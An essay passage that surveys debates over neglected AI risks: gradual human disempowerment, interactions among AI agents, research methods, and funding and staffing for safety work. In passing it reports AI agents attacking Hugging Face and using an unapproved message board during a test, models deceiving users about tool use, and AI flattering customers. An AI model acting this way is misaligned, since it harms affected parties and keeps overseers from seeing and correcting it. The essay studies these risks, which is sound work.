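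He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. Customers would notice false answers wherever they could check them, so developers would have to make AI truthful there, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions that nobody can check. Companies could also keep a truthful model for their own use. He guessed that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite solved alignment were about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or from a few people gaining extreme power.

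Some leaders might hear the warning and carry on. One of the paper's co-authors suggested that powerful people could accept a deal in which they are rich for the next hundred years and their AI does as it pleases after that. Each person who took such a deal would put pressure on others to match it, because people need power now to have any later. The claim that loyal AI prevents disasters that everyone dislikes could still be true, but loyal AI would do little to protect people whose leaders don't mind the result.

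### Handing over control and waiting to act

Davidson doesn't accept that giving decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions over to aligned AI could increase people's effective control over what happens, just as an owner who hires an excellent manager may get more of what she wants than she would by running the company herself. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over, and that people may reasonably come to see human decision-making as a security risk, as they would if a ten-year-old made the big decisions.

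This is a good objection to measuring people's influence by the number of decisions they make. But the owner can dismiss her manager and change her mind about what she wants from the company. If she loses both powers, she has less control even if the manager keeps doing good work. So Davidson's argument is much stronger when people can reverse the handover.

His case for postponing most of the work rests partly on the same trust in AI. He argues that a gradual problem gives people time to learn, that powerful AI could help them respond, and that if everybody were losing out, everybody would have a strong reason to fix it. He also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Companies could have millions of systems work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next.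 If they weren't, the danger would probably be a system seeking power, which alignment researchers already study.

Davidson admits that the systems might remain partly misaligned anyway. One commenter in the 2025 exchange summarised Kulveit's apparent view that alignment would improve slowly and need people for decades. A system could look aligned in every test and still cause harm that appeared only after many years. Companies might also build systems that lack the skill to study slow social change, because such work offers little quick feedback to train on. The commenter also gave the opposing view, that if AI with general human ability couldn't notice the problem, people couldn't either, so thinking about it now would be pointless.

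Even a slow problem can have a deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 90% of the influence over their government and lose five percentage points a year. If they need at least 50% to pass a reform that takes four years to prepare, they have to start by the end of the fourth year, when they still hold 70% and many may not think anything is wrong. So it makes sense to wait before choosing detailed policies, but only if somebody is measuring the loss and people have agreed roughly when to act.

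### Where another researcher would help most

Soon after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Rohin Shah reviewed both stories and found them much alike, except that Critch presented his mainly as a coordination failure and Christiano presented his as an alignment failure. Shah thought each story needed both failures and would stop being plausible if people fixed either one. For example, if the two failures are independent, each has a 50% chance, and the disaster needs both, the risk is 25%. Halving the chance of either failure cuts the risk to 12.5%, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to change.

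Shah guessed that, other things being equal, additional technical research would do more good on alignment. But he thought this mattered less than which subject a researcher found more interesting, and Critch agreed enthusiastically. Critch again argued for work on coordination on the grounds that companies have commercial reasons to do much of the alignment work themselves. He wanted to persuade some newcomers who cared about catastrophe to study how AI-run companies and countries could bargain, but he didn't want Christiano to change fields.

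Christiano was doubtful about the technical work Critch recommended, such as training many agents together. He thought researchers would usually achieve more by helping today's people and institutions cooperate. The commenter who trusted governments to step in added that aligned AI could do the technical work later, while the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI. These replies are an argument for leaving some technical problems to future AI, but they also support Critch's view that alignment research isn't the only thing worth doing.

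### Which premise fails

The participants often disagreed because they meant different things by "aligned".

| What "aligned" means | The premise most open to doubt | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does what its developer wants, with no egregious failures | It warns people in time | It may miss slow harms, or its developer may prefer AI that flatters customers |
| The AI faithfully serves a firm or state | It serves a person | An institution's interests can differ from those of its owners or citizens |
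| The AI faithfully serves one person and tells them the truth | Warned people can reach an agreement | They may not trust one another's promises, or some may accept the risk |
| The AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought | None, if the most powerful systems all meet this standard | People would first have to settle whose wishes count |

Kulveit says his argument works under roughly the first meaning and fails under the last. Davidson replied that if AI were aligned in that first sense, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. They still disagree after settling on a definition, so the dispute is partly about facts.

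One of those facts is whom companies and governments will make their AI obey. Evidence would include their contracts, the rules they write for their models, and how the systems behave when a user's interests conflict with the company's. Another is how well AI can predict slow social harm. Researchers could ask models to forecast the effects of new laws or products, then compare the forecasts with what happened several years later. They could also compare firms that keep people in charge with similar firms that don't, to see how much supervision costs. Whether a few governments could stop a disaster together depends on how quickly smaller firms and countries catch up with the leaders. Researchers can track this by measuring how long cheap or freely available models take to match the best ones.

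## Why the usual research methods fit these risks poorly

Christiano, Critch, Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about facts that take years to observe. To find out whether AI can foresee slow social harm, for example, a researcher has to wait and see what a new law does. Most AI safety research gets answers much faster, because it tests one system at a time.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how well this can work. To predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at its post-release results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over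 four releases.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The method was much less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its average score was no better than assuming that nothing would change, and one form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted.

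Even so, the researchers had one model to test, results soon after release, a score for each prediction, and an employer that could retrain or delay the model. They also traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test and the real product, and engineers can reduce those differences.

The critics' risks lack these conditions to different degrees.

| What the research needs | One model | Interactions among agents | Competition that wears down oversight | Gradual loss of influence |
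|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to test | A model that researchers can copy and reset | A changing mix of agents, often from several companies | An industry | An economy, a culture and a state |
| Feedback | Hours to months | Days or longer | Months to years | Possibly decades |
| A score | Rate of bad replies | Result for the group, such as the price buyers pay | Share of decisions that people check, and the harm from the rest | No agreed measure |
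| Something to compare with | The same model in other conditions | The same agents kept apart | Firms that kept human review, though they chose to | No society that AI leaves untouched |
| Someone who can apply a fix | The developer | Several developers and their customers | Regulators, or rivals by agreement | Governments and citizens, who may be losing influence themselves |

Of these risks, interactions among agents fit the usual research methods best. OpenAI ran every agent in the July attack on Hugging Face, so it could change the conditions for all of them. If the agents had belonged to five companies, no single company could have done that.

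Competition and gradual disempowerment are harder to study, partly because the harm may appear only across a whole population. Suppose AI helps one student write a job application. The student gains, and a rater would give the conversation a good score. If every student does this, employers can no longer tell applicants apart and may go back to hiring people they know. A study of individual conversations would miss this harm, however many conversations it covered.

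A country that restricted AI wouldn't be a clean comparison either, because it would still trade with countries that used AI, compete with them militarily and read what their AI systems wrote.

### Two calculations

**Line-ups.** Suppose a team of agents has six distinct roles, such as buyer, seller and auditor, and any of ten models can fill each role. The number of possible teams is

$$10^6 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

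Testing the models one at a time takes ten tests. If each role also had two possible sets of instructions, there would be 64 million teams.

Researchers don't have to test every possible team, partly because many real teams run on a single model. If a failure depends only on which models fill two of the roles, about 120 well-chosen teams are enough to include every such pair. But testing only those teams can miss failures that need three or more particular models together, and nobody knows in advance how common those are.

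**Clean runs.** Suppose researchers run a system 3,000 times and see no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If a system completes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000. At a million interactions a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million runs without a failure. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use.

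Tests of single models have this problem too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. It proposes measuring how the chance of a bad reply grows from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1%, and extrapolating the trend to rarer prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a method designed for rare events to estimate the probability of severe resource consumption in twelve models.

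These methods start from a fixed range of prompts. In a group, much of what each agent reads comes from the other agents, so replacing one changes the range. Long runs also take far more time than single questions. Three million one-day runs would take about 8,200 years back to back. If there were a million possible teams, 3,000 runs could test only 0.3% of them once each.

### Simulated societies of language models

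A cheaper option is to simulate a society with language models and watch what happens. If the models stand in for people, the simulation's accuracy depends on how well they imitate people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed such simulations and found that many researchers checked only whether the behaviour looked believable. Even the most careful studies didn't show that their results were accurate enough for their purpose.

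The evidence on whether models behave like people is mixed. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) cites studies in which models given a personality produced reliable scores on personality tests. It also cites work showing that models are less sensitive than people when making decisions, and that larger models don't make more human-like choices.

Small details of the set-up can also decide the result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and described the player's personality in prose, as a list or as a table, without changing the meaning. The choice of format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by one point in another leading model. Someone using GPT-5.2 to study whether cooperation survives competition could therefore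 get opposite answers depending on how the personality description was formatted.

A simulation should at least survive changes like that. It should also reproduce results from real experiments before anyone trusts its new predictions, a two-stage check that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes. But those results may be in the model's training data. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model can replay a historical event it was trained on and appear to simulate it successfully. The safest check is to test the simulation's predictions about something that hasn't happened yet.

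A validated simulation may also be valid only for a narrow case. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tried to imitate users of X in English and German, and argue that researchers should measure realism in the setting where they fitted the model. A good imitation of X users in 2025 is weak evidence of how voters would behave in an economy with almost no jobs. And if simulated citizens lose influence, the simulated mechanism is enough to cause the loss, but other mechanisms could cause it too.

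Imitation matters less when researchers study how AI agents will treat one another, because they can test the same agents that are in use. But the test conditions still have to match those of real use. *Form Without Function* (2026) studied agents on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, and found that they fell short of the promising results of earlier simulations. Researchers had given the simulated agents goals, memories and a social setting, whereas the Moltbook agents had minimal instructions and no memory between sessions. So simulations can exaggerate how well agents organise themselves, although the Hugging Face attack shows that real agents sometimes organise very well.

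### Pilots and real traffic

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing first in simple simulations, then in an isolated copy of the real environment, then in a small supervised pilot, and finally in full use with monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that testers should assemble the whole system and run it for many rounds, since individually safe agents can fail together and such failures take time to develop. Testers could check whether the early stages are informative by writing down predictions for the next stage and comparing them with the results, as Williams and colleagues did for single models.

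Staged testing is probably the best method available to a company that controls its whole system. It works less well for social effects, because a pilot is small. If one hospital replaces its clerks with AI, the pilot may show little hardship because the clerks can look for work at other hospitals, which they couldn't do if every hospital replaced its clerks. A trial covering a whole region would show more, but it would have to last for years, and people could still move away or find work elsewhere.

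Researchers can also watch agents that are already in use. Many agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 MCP tools and compared ways of monitoring agents:

- Public tools are easy to track automatically, but companies keep many of their tools private.
- News and company websites can reveal a new use as soon as a firm announces it, but show only what firms announce.
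- Surveys of regulated companies could reveal private uses, but take a lot of work and can lag by months or a year.
- AI companies' own records show real use, but depend on agreements to share data, and probably miss some of the highest-stakes uses.

Outsiders see even less of systems with good security. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) could closely examine only the tools that servers listed without requiring a login. Moltbook is unusually open, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) provides a cleaned public dataset of its posts, but an earlier collection described in that paper covers only two weeks.

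OpenAI says that outside evaluators generally can't see real user conversations because labs keep them private. Williams and colleagues found that public chat data gave weaker but still useful predictions, so outsiders can do some of this work. But when agents from two companies bargain, each company may record only its own side. A system for monitoring these exchanges would itself need testing, for example by staging harmless incidents without telling its operators. Even a good system would detect failures only after they started.

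### History, old text and economic models

The critics often argue from historical examples, such as oil states, child monarchs and the landed aristocracy, which are easy to pick to suit the argument. Duvenaud told Wiblin that liberal democracy spread through competition, because schooling people and giving them a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war. A fair test of this would use a list of countries chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes, and include those that needed mass armies but didn't extend the vote. A strong pattern would support the idea that states serve the people they need, but not the further claim that they neglect people they don't.

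Duvenaud describes research on gradual disempowerment as at a "beta" stage. One project he hopes for is a language model trained only on text from before some date, such as 1950. Researchers could ask it to forecast what came next, check the answers, and use what they learn to forecast the effects of policies today. An ordinary model would be useless for this because it was trained on text describing what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that even companies' stated cutoff dates are unreliable, since a model may contain information about events up to a few months later.

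The first such models are promising but weak. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on English text from before 1931. It predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less well than descriptions of earlier events, as intended. But some later material had slipped into the training text, so the model had also learned some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training text was filtered more strictly. It answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 77% for a modern model about half its size.

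Finance researchers have built models with more recent cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its models as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events were. But there may be too few outcomes to show whether a forecaster is any good. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested forecasts of economic growth over 50 quarters, and its main test could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 9 to 13%. Every improvement it measured was smaller. Anyone forecasting changes in people's political influence would have far fewer outcomes to check. And if AI changes how societies work, forecasting the 1950s well wouldn't guarantee forecasting the 2030s well.

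Economic models avoid the problem of training data, but their conclusions depend on numbers that researchers haven't measured. Christiano's argument about saving rates, for example, works only if looking after people is cheap. Researchers could estimate the cost of supervision in some firms, use it to predict which other firms will drop human review, and check the predictions. Until then, the models are more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion than for testing whether it's true.

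### Missing methods or missing incentives

These difficulties suggest an innocent explanation for neglect, that researchers avoid the critics' questions because they have no good way to answer them. The other explanation is that journals, employers and companies reward work that produces a score. A better result on a known test is easier to publish or show to an employer than a careful argument about the next thirty years.

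Some of the evidence points to incentives. Rewriting a prompt and rerunning a simulation takes little effort, yet Ye and colleagues say few studies check whether their group results survive such changes. Larooij and Törnberg found little awareness of earlier debates about social simulation, though researchers had worked on how to validate simulations long before language models. A lack of methods can't explain why researchers don't use existing ones. Companies also have more reason to study their own products than interactions between everyone's products, since rivals would benefit just as much from research on those interactions.

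The history of GovSim, the shared fish lake, fits both explanations. It gave researchers a standard test of cooperation in 2024, and several research teams built on it within two years. They were evidently willing to study groups of agents when they had a way to score the results. But the test also drew them towards problems that resemble five fishermen sharing a lake, and away from messier ones.

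Incentives probably explain the neglect of interactions among agents better than missing methods do, because companies could run many of the experiments now. Gradual disempowerment is neglected more because researchers lack methods for studying it. Better rewards would bring more people to the subject, but they still could not run experiments on a whole society.

A critic can reply that early alignment work had no experiments either. When Bostrom wrote in 2012 about agents that cooperate only while it suits them, nobody had a system that could behave this way. Researchers can now test language models for deception and hidden goals. On this view, a lack of experiments is a reason to do the theory first, so that people know what to look for when experiments become possible.

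This reply works well for interactions among agents, because those systems now exist and theorists had already described much of what could go wrong. It is weaker for gradual disempowerment, because a full experiment would be the event itself. Climate scientists also have only one planet, but they can rely on well-tested physics, and nobody has equally reliable laws for how states treat people they don't need. Theory written before the evidence also contains mistakes. Drexler expected specialised services, but companies built general models, and his mistake became clear within a few years. A similar mistake about gradual disempowerment could take decades to find.

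## How much attention these risks now receive

People who call a problem neglected may mean that few researchers work on it, that too few do given the size of the danger, or that one more would achieve an unusual amount. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a thousand researchers may still be too few if the danger is large.

### Counting people

The most detailed count of technical work is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. Arb Research sorts papers and blog posts into research agendas and estimates the number of full-time staff working on many of the agendas. The table lists the six agendas it groups under "Multi-agent first", with a few others for comparison.

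| Research agenda | Under "Multi-agent first"? | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's behaviour through training | No | over 500 |
| Testing what models can do | No | over 100 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | No | 10–50 |
| Tools for testing and aligning several AIs | Yes | 10–15 |
| Theory of how several AIs behave together | Yes | 10 |
| Whose values AI should serve | Yes | 5–15 |
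| Aligning institutions, markets and cultures | Yes | 5–10 |
| Rules for AI based on a social contract | Yes | 5–10 |
| Fitting AI into good human practices | Yes | 5 |
| A mathematical theory of intelligent agents | No | 3 |

The six multi-agent agendas add up to between 40 and 65 people. Only two of them, tools and theory, deal mainly with interactions among AI systems, and together they have 20 to 25 people. That total may include some people twice, because seven of the nine people listed under tools also appear under theory. These are rough estimates, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says it isn't expert in most of them.

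The figure of over 500 also needs care, since it includes the teams that do the final stage of model training at most AI companies, and Arb Research offers it only "in some sense". Many of those people would do the same work if nobody feared a catastrophe, because customers want models that follow instructions. Some research on single systems also involves very few people, such as the three working on the mathematical theory of agents. Multi-agent research is therefore small compared with companies' work on their own products, but not compared with the more theoretical kinds of alignment research.

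The review leaves out policy, strategy and what it calls indirect risk, so it misses most of the people who might study arms races or job losses. It includes "Gradual Disempowerment" as a single paper under the agenda on whose values AI should serve.

In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and that the number for many other risks is "in the tens". It doesn't give a figure for each risk, but this fits Arb Research's estimates for multi-agent work. 80,000 Hours' separate profile of gradual disempowerment names four organisations where people might do relevant research, including Coefficient Giving, a funder with many other interests. The list suggests that the field is small, but it doesn't show how many people work in it.

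The number of people working on structural risk is the hardest to estimate. If structural risk is mainly a way of looking at other risks, as Whittlestone and her co-author concluded, a specialist in nuclear arms control or competition law may be working on it without ever using the term. The total would be large if it included all such specialists and very small if it included only people who use the term.

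### Counting money

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a 10 million dollar call for research proposals, together with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is also a sponsor. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, allows projects to last one or two years and ask for up to 1 million dollars each. Smaller, exploratory projects can ask for up to 300,000 dollars.

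Assuming a researcher costs 200,000 dollars a year, 10 million dollars pays for 25 people for two years, about as many as Arb Research counted working on multi-agent tools and theory combined. The funding call could roughly double that work for a while if the money brings in new people instead of paying those already there. It is too early to know whether it will, because the sponsors planned to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026.

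The call is also large compared with the foundation's earlier funding. A Cooperative AI Foundation page from July 2025 describes five grants totaling roughly $570,000 at the exchange rates of the time. They funded research on subjects including whether training makes AI agents spiteful, how to measure an AI's ability to coerce, and how AI could help negotiators in humanitarian crises. The page leaves out four other grants from that year, so the increase is probably smaller than the difference between the two totals.

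Other funders support similar work, though it is hard to say how much:

- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave over 5 million dollars to 11 projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At least one of them is about overseeing networks of agents.
- The Foresight Institute asks for proposals on multi-agent security in its *Request for Proposals*. It awards between 4.5 and 5.5 million dollars a year, but that total may include other subjects.

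For comparison, Arb Research lists a funding call by Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that offered 40 million dollars across 21 areas of technical safety research. That is an average of about 1.9 million per area, so 10 million for multi-agent safety alone is generous by the standards of charitable funding. It is small beside what AI companies spend on salaries and computing to train and test their own models, though outsiders can't calculate that total.

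None of these sums was set aside for gradual disempowerment. A grant for research on how AI agents bargain might one day help people keep their influence, but that isn't its purpose.

### Effort against the size of the danger

Judging whether the critics' risks get their fair share of effort requires an estimate of how large those risks are. Clarke and colleagues made an early attempt in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause.

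Clarke and colleagues described five scenarios: a Bostrom-style takeover by a superintelligence, the two kinds of failure in Christiano's essay, war, and misuse. They also included an option for "other scenarios". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were somewhat higher, at 15 to 18% for each of the five and 25% for "other scenarios".

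On average, these researchers attributed less than a fifth of the danger to a superintelligence takeover, which is strong support for the share claim from inside the field. But the median respondent gave a total of 50% to the takeover and Christiano's two failures, all of which involve misaligned AI. (This is more than the sum of the three medians because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up.) So respondents typically thought about half the danger was the kind that alignment researchers were already trying to prevent, even if they mostly pictured it differently.

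The other half doesn't all support the critics either, because it includes misuse. Critch published his production web scenario the following year, and Kulveit and colleagues published theirs in 2025, so respondents couldn't choose either by name. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and Clarke and colleagues say most of these had never been written up publicly.

The answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent thought it had a 70% or higher chance of being the cause. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario, though this may only mean that they expected something else to go wrong first.

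Newer surveys don't replace this one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, and found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Surveying only safety researchers therefore leaves out many sceptics, while a wider survey includes people who may never have heard of the scenarios.

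*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025, in which the experts saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as before, and then if companies and governments took sensible, affordable precautions.

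| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts rated competition about as dangerous as misalignment, which is roughly what the critics would expect. They also thought precautions would reduce the risk from competition more than the risk from misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger reductions may just reflect higher starting points, but these two risks started at almost the same level. The difference might still come from who rated each risk, because each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

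These figures are much less useful for comparing the routes to an existential catastrophe. Here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, which would leave humanity in charge of its future. A five-year horizon is also too short to capture much of a process that might take decades, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have found slow social changes harder to picture than attacks. Saeri and colleagues also define the danger of competition partly as the release of unsafe systems, so one disaster could count under both competition and misalignment. The experts were volunteers, who may worry more than most of their peers.

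Whether these risks get a proportionate share of effort depends on how large they are and on how much other safety work also helps with them. Nobody has measured how much it helps. Suppose 1,000 people work on catastrophic AI risk, 50 of them on the routes to catastrophe that critics call neglected, and those routes carry 20% of the danger. A proportionate share would be 200 people. If a fifth of what the other 950 do also helps with those routes, that adds the equivalent of 190 people, for a total of 240. If only a twentieth helps, it adds about 48, for a total of about 98, or half the proportionate share.

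### What one more researcher would add

The Oxford-born tradition of "effective altruism", to which 80,000 Hours belongs, approaches neglect from the point of view of someone choosing a career. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person has most effect on a problem that is large, solvable and neglected. 80,000 Hours has defined solvability as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. As a rough formula, the value of one more person is

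$$\frac{R \times s}{N}$$

where $R$ is the size of the risk, $s$ is the share that a doubling would solve, and $N$ is the number of people already working on it. The formula treats everybody who joins during the doubling as equally useful.

Working in a small field is a good choice only if its problem is tractable enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose alignment research addresses a risk of 10 percentage points and has 1,000 people, and doubling that number would solve 5% of the problem. One more person then removes 0.0005 points of risk. Suppose research on gradual disempowerment addresses a risk of 5 points and has 50 people, and doubling that number would solve only 1% of the problem. One more person there removes 0.001 points, twice as much, although the problem is smaller and harder. If doubling would solve only 0.4%, one more person would remove 0.0004 points and would do more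 good in alignment.

Some evidence suggests that extra effort on research into interactions among agents would achieve something. Researchers can run the experiments now, and many want to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, up 35% on the year before. The foundation says many of the proposals were good, although it has an interest in saying so. If it's right, the field needs money and supervisors more than it needs willing students, and somebody who could supervise five of the rejected applicants might add more than another applicant would.

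Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether doubling the effort would solve 5% of the problem or nothing. 80,000 Hours lists the possible lack of good solutions as a reason someone might not work on it. It advises studying the problem first, with help from historians, economists and political scientists as well as people who know machine learning. That seems sensible, since a new researcher could find out early on whether the problem is solvable.

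### Who has taken up the critiques

Of the subjects that critics say AI safety neglects, cooperative AI now has the most institutional support, including a foundation, grants, a summer school and PhD fellowships. The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed its first chief executive in September 2026.

The gradual-disempowerment argument spread mostly through other people's writing. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the shorter paper by Kulveit and colleagues as a position paper in 2025, which means reviewers thought it worth debating but did not necessarily agree with it. By August 2026, Jedlička was describing gradual scenarios as a new class, with several examples besides Kulveit's. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, presents a mathematical model of whether people can keep governing AI. The model includes both processes in Christiano's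 essay and draws on "Gradual Disempowerment".

Duvenaud has been promoting some practical projects. He told Wiblin about Workshop Labs, which is trying to let people build and own digital copies of their professional expertise, so they would still have something to sell. He also wants the principles that companies write for their AI systems to have the same legal and social weight as national constitutions. Neither project needs an agreed theory of gradual disempowerment to be useful, which may help explain why people are starting with them.

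80,000 Hours has a profile of gradual disempowerment built around the six claims in Kulveit's paper. The organisation calls the danger "potentially very important" but is very uncertain how likely it is, and marks the profile as exploratory. It lists gradual disempowerment under "emerging priorities" and AI systems that seek power under "core problems". Catastrophic misuse of AI is also an emerging priority, so the label may reflect how settled the organisation's views are more than the size of the danger. Extreme concentration of power and conflict between great powers are core problems too, so some of the critics' concerns are already in the top category under other names.

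AI companies have changed their research more than their organisation in response to these risks. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), starts from a single model. Its first line of defence against misalignment is to build an aligned model, and its second is to limit the damage from a misaligned one by monitoring it and restricting its access. "Distributional AGI Safety", a later DeepMind paper, considers the possibility that very capable AI emerges from a network of less capable systems with different tools and data. DeepMind is also helping to fund the 10-million-dollar call.

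Arb Research's list of the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 includes teams for interpretability, oversight, control, robustness and the welfare of AI models, but none named for interactions among agents or the gradual loss of human influence. A team that studies control or society may still cover these subjects. Anthropic, for example, had no team named for either one but studied how people hand over their judgement to Claude, and that study shares two authors with "Gradual Disempowerment". Arb Research also estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of five large companies. Any new team for the critics' risks would compete for part of a small budget.

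Governments have begun to treat groups of AI agents as a subject in their own right. ARIA's programme "Scaling Trust" is about ways for agents to make secure agreements with one another without a middleman, which is close to the commitment problems that Dafoe and Clifton described. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published by Singapore's AI safety institute, comes with a report on managing the risks of agents, which includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its ten principles. The main document has a section on monitoring the AI ecosystem and another on infrastructure and institutions for agents. These subjects suggest that the field worries about more than a single takeover.

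### Influence or coincidence

Some of this attention would have come anyway. Companies deploy large numbers of agents, so they and their regulators have to learn how those agents behave together. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it was clear even without a paper on emergent agency that messages between agents could be dangerous. The spread of AI into offices would also have made people ask about jobs and dependence even if Kulveit had not written about them.

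The text of the 2026 call is the best evidence that the critics had an effect of their own. The sponsors say that three recent works inspired it: DeepMind's paper on distributional AGI, ARIA's case for its programme, and the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. They say these built on earlier work by Drexler, Critch and Krueger, Clifton, Dafoe and others. They also cite Hammond's report for the view that "focusing only on the safety and alignment of individual models is insufficient". This is a mild version of the transfer claim, and a leading AI company endorsed it in a call that it helped fund.

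The call appeared on 11 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it. The spread of agents could have, and the call opens with that topic.

One reason to discount this evidence is that the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the sponsors, published the Hammond report, so critics were partly citing themselves. Another is that academic lists of earlier work tend to be generous. This one goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1986 and includes other research on groups of agents that had nothing to do with the critics' complaint. The list shows that the sponsors knew the critiques, but not that the critiques changed how they spent the money. The foundation itself is stronger evidence of the critics' influence, since Dafoe's 2020 paper inspired its work, and without the foundation there might have been nobody to organise the call.

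Drexler's influence is the hardest to distinguish from that of events. DeepMind's picture of very capable AI built from many limited systems resembles his, and the call lists his 2019 report. But companies have been combining agents into teams for commercial reasons, and a researcher could get the same idea from their products. The call doesn't name Hanson or Kulveit and colleagues, though its sponsors say the list is incomplete.

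Influence is easier to trace for gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours credits "Gradual Disempowerment" directly in its profile, which no single incident forced it to write. Saeri and colleagues use the paper's central idea, which they take from a recent analysis, to explain why technical safeguards can't remove risks like power centralisation. The paper seems to have changed how some people describe the problem, but it has had much less visible effect on what anybody does about it.

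### From papers to thresholds

A company can publish papers about groups of agents, help to fund research on them and still run its own agents as before. A safety framework is a firmer test of a company's attention to these risks, because it can commit the company in advance to act when something crosses a threshold. Capability thresholds like those in Anthropic's original scaling policy fit dangers from a single model, such as the ability to help make a weapon, but not dangers from a group of agents that can do what no member can, or from a market in which every firm drops its human checks at the same time.

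Developers could in principle set thresholds for groups of agents. For example, a developer could promise to stop any test in which agents begin using a channel that nobody approved. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop its test in June 2026, when staff found the agents' message board but let the test go on. The rule would end some harmless tests too. Developers could also let agents exchange messages only in groups no larger than those they have tested.

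In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo on establishing principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI. Its title suggests that the foundation thinks these thresholds still have to be worked out. The delay is partly practical, because a company that tests only its own agents can't know how they will interact with another company's. Two companies would have to agree on a test and on which of them must stop if it goes badly.

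Gradual disempowerment would need different kinds of thresholds, which a company couldn't set alone. For example, a government could decide to review its use of AI once people check fewer than half of its decisions about benefits or bail. It would first need to know that share, and the index that Turan and others were planning is still the closest anyone has come to providing such measurements.
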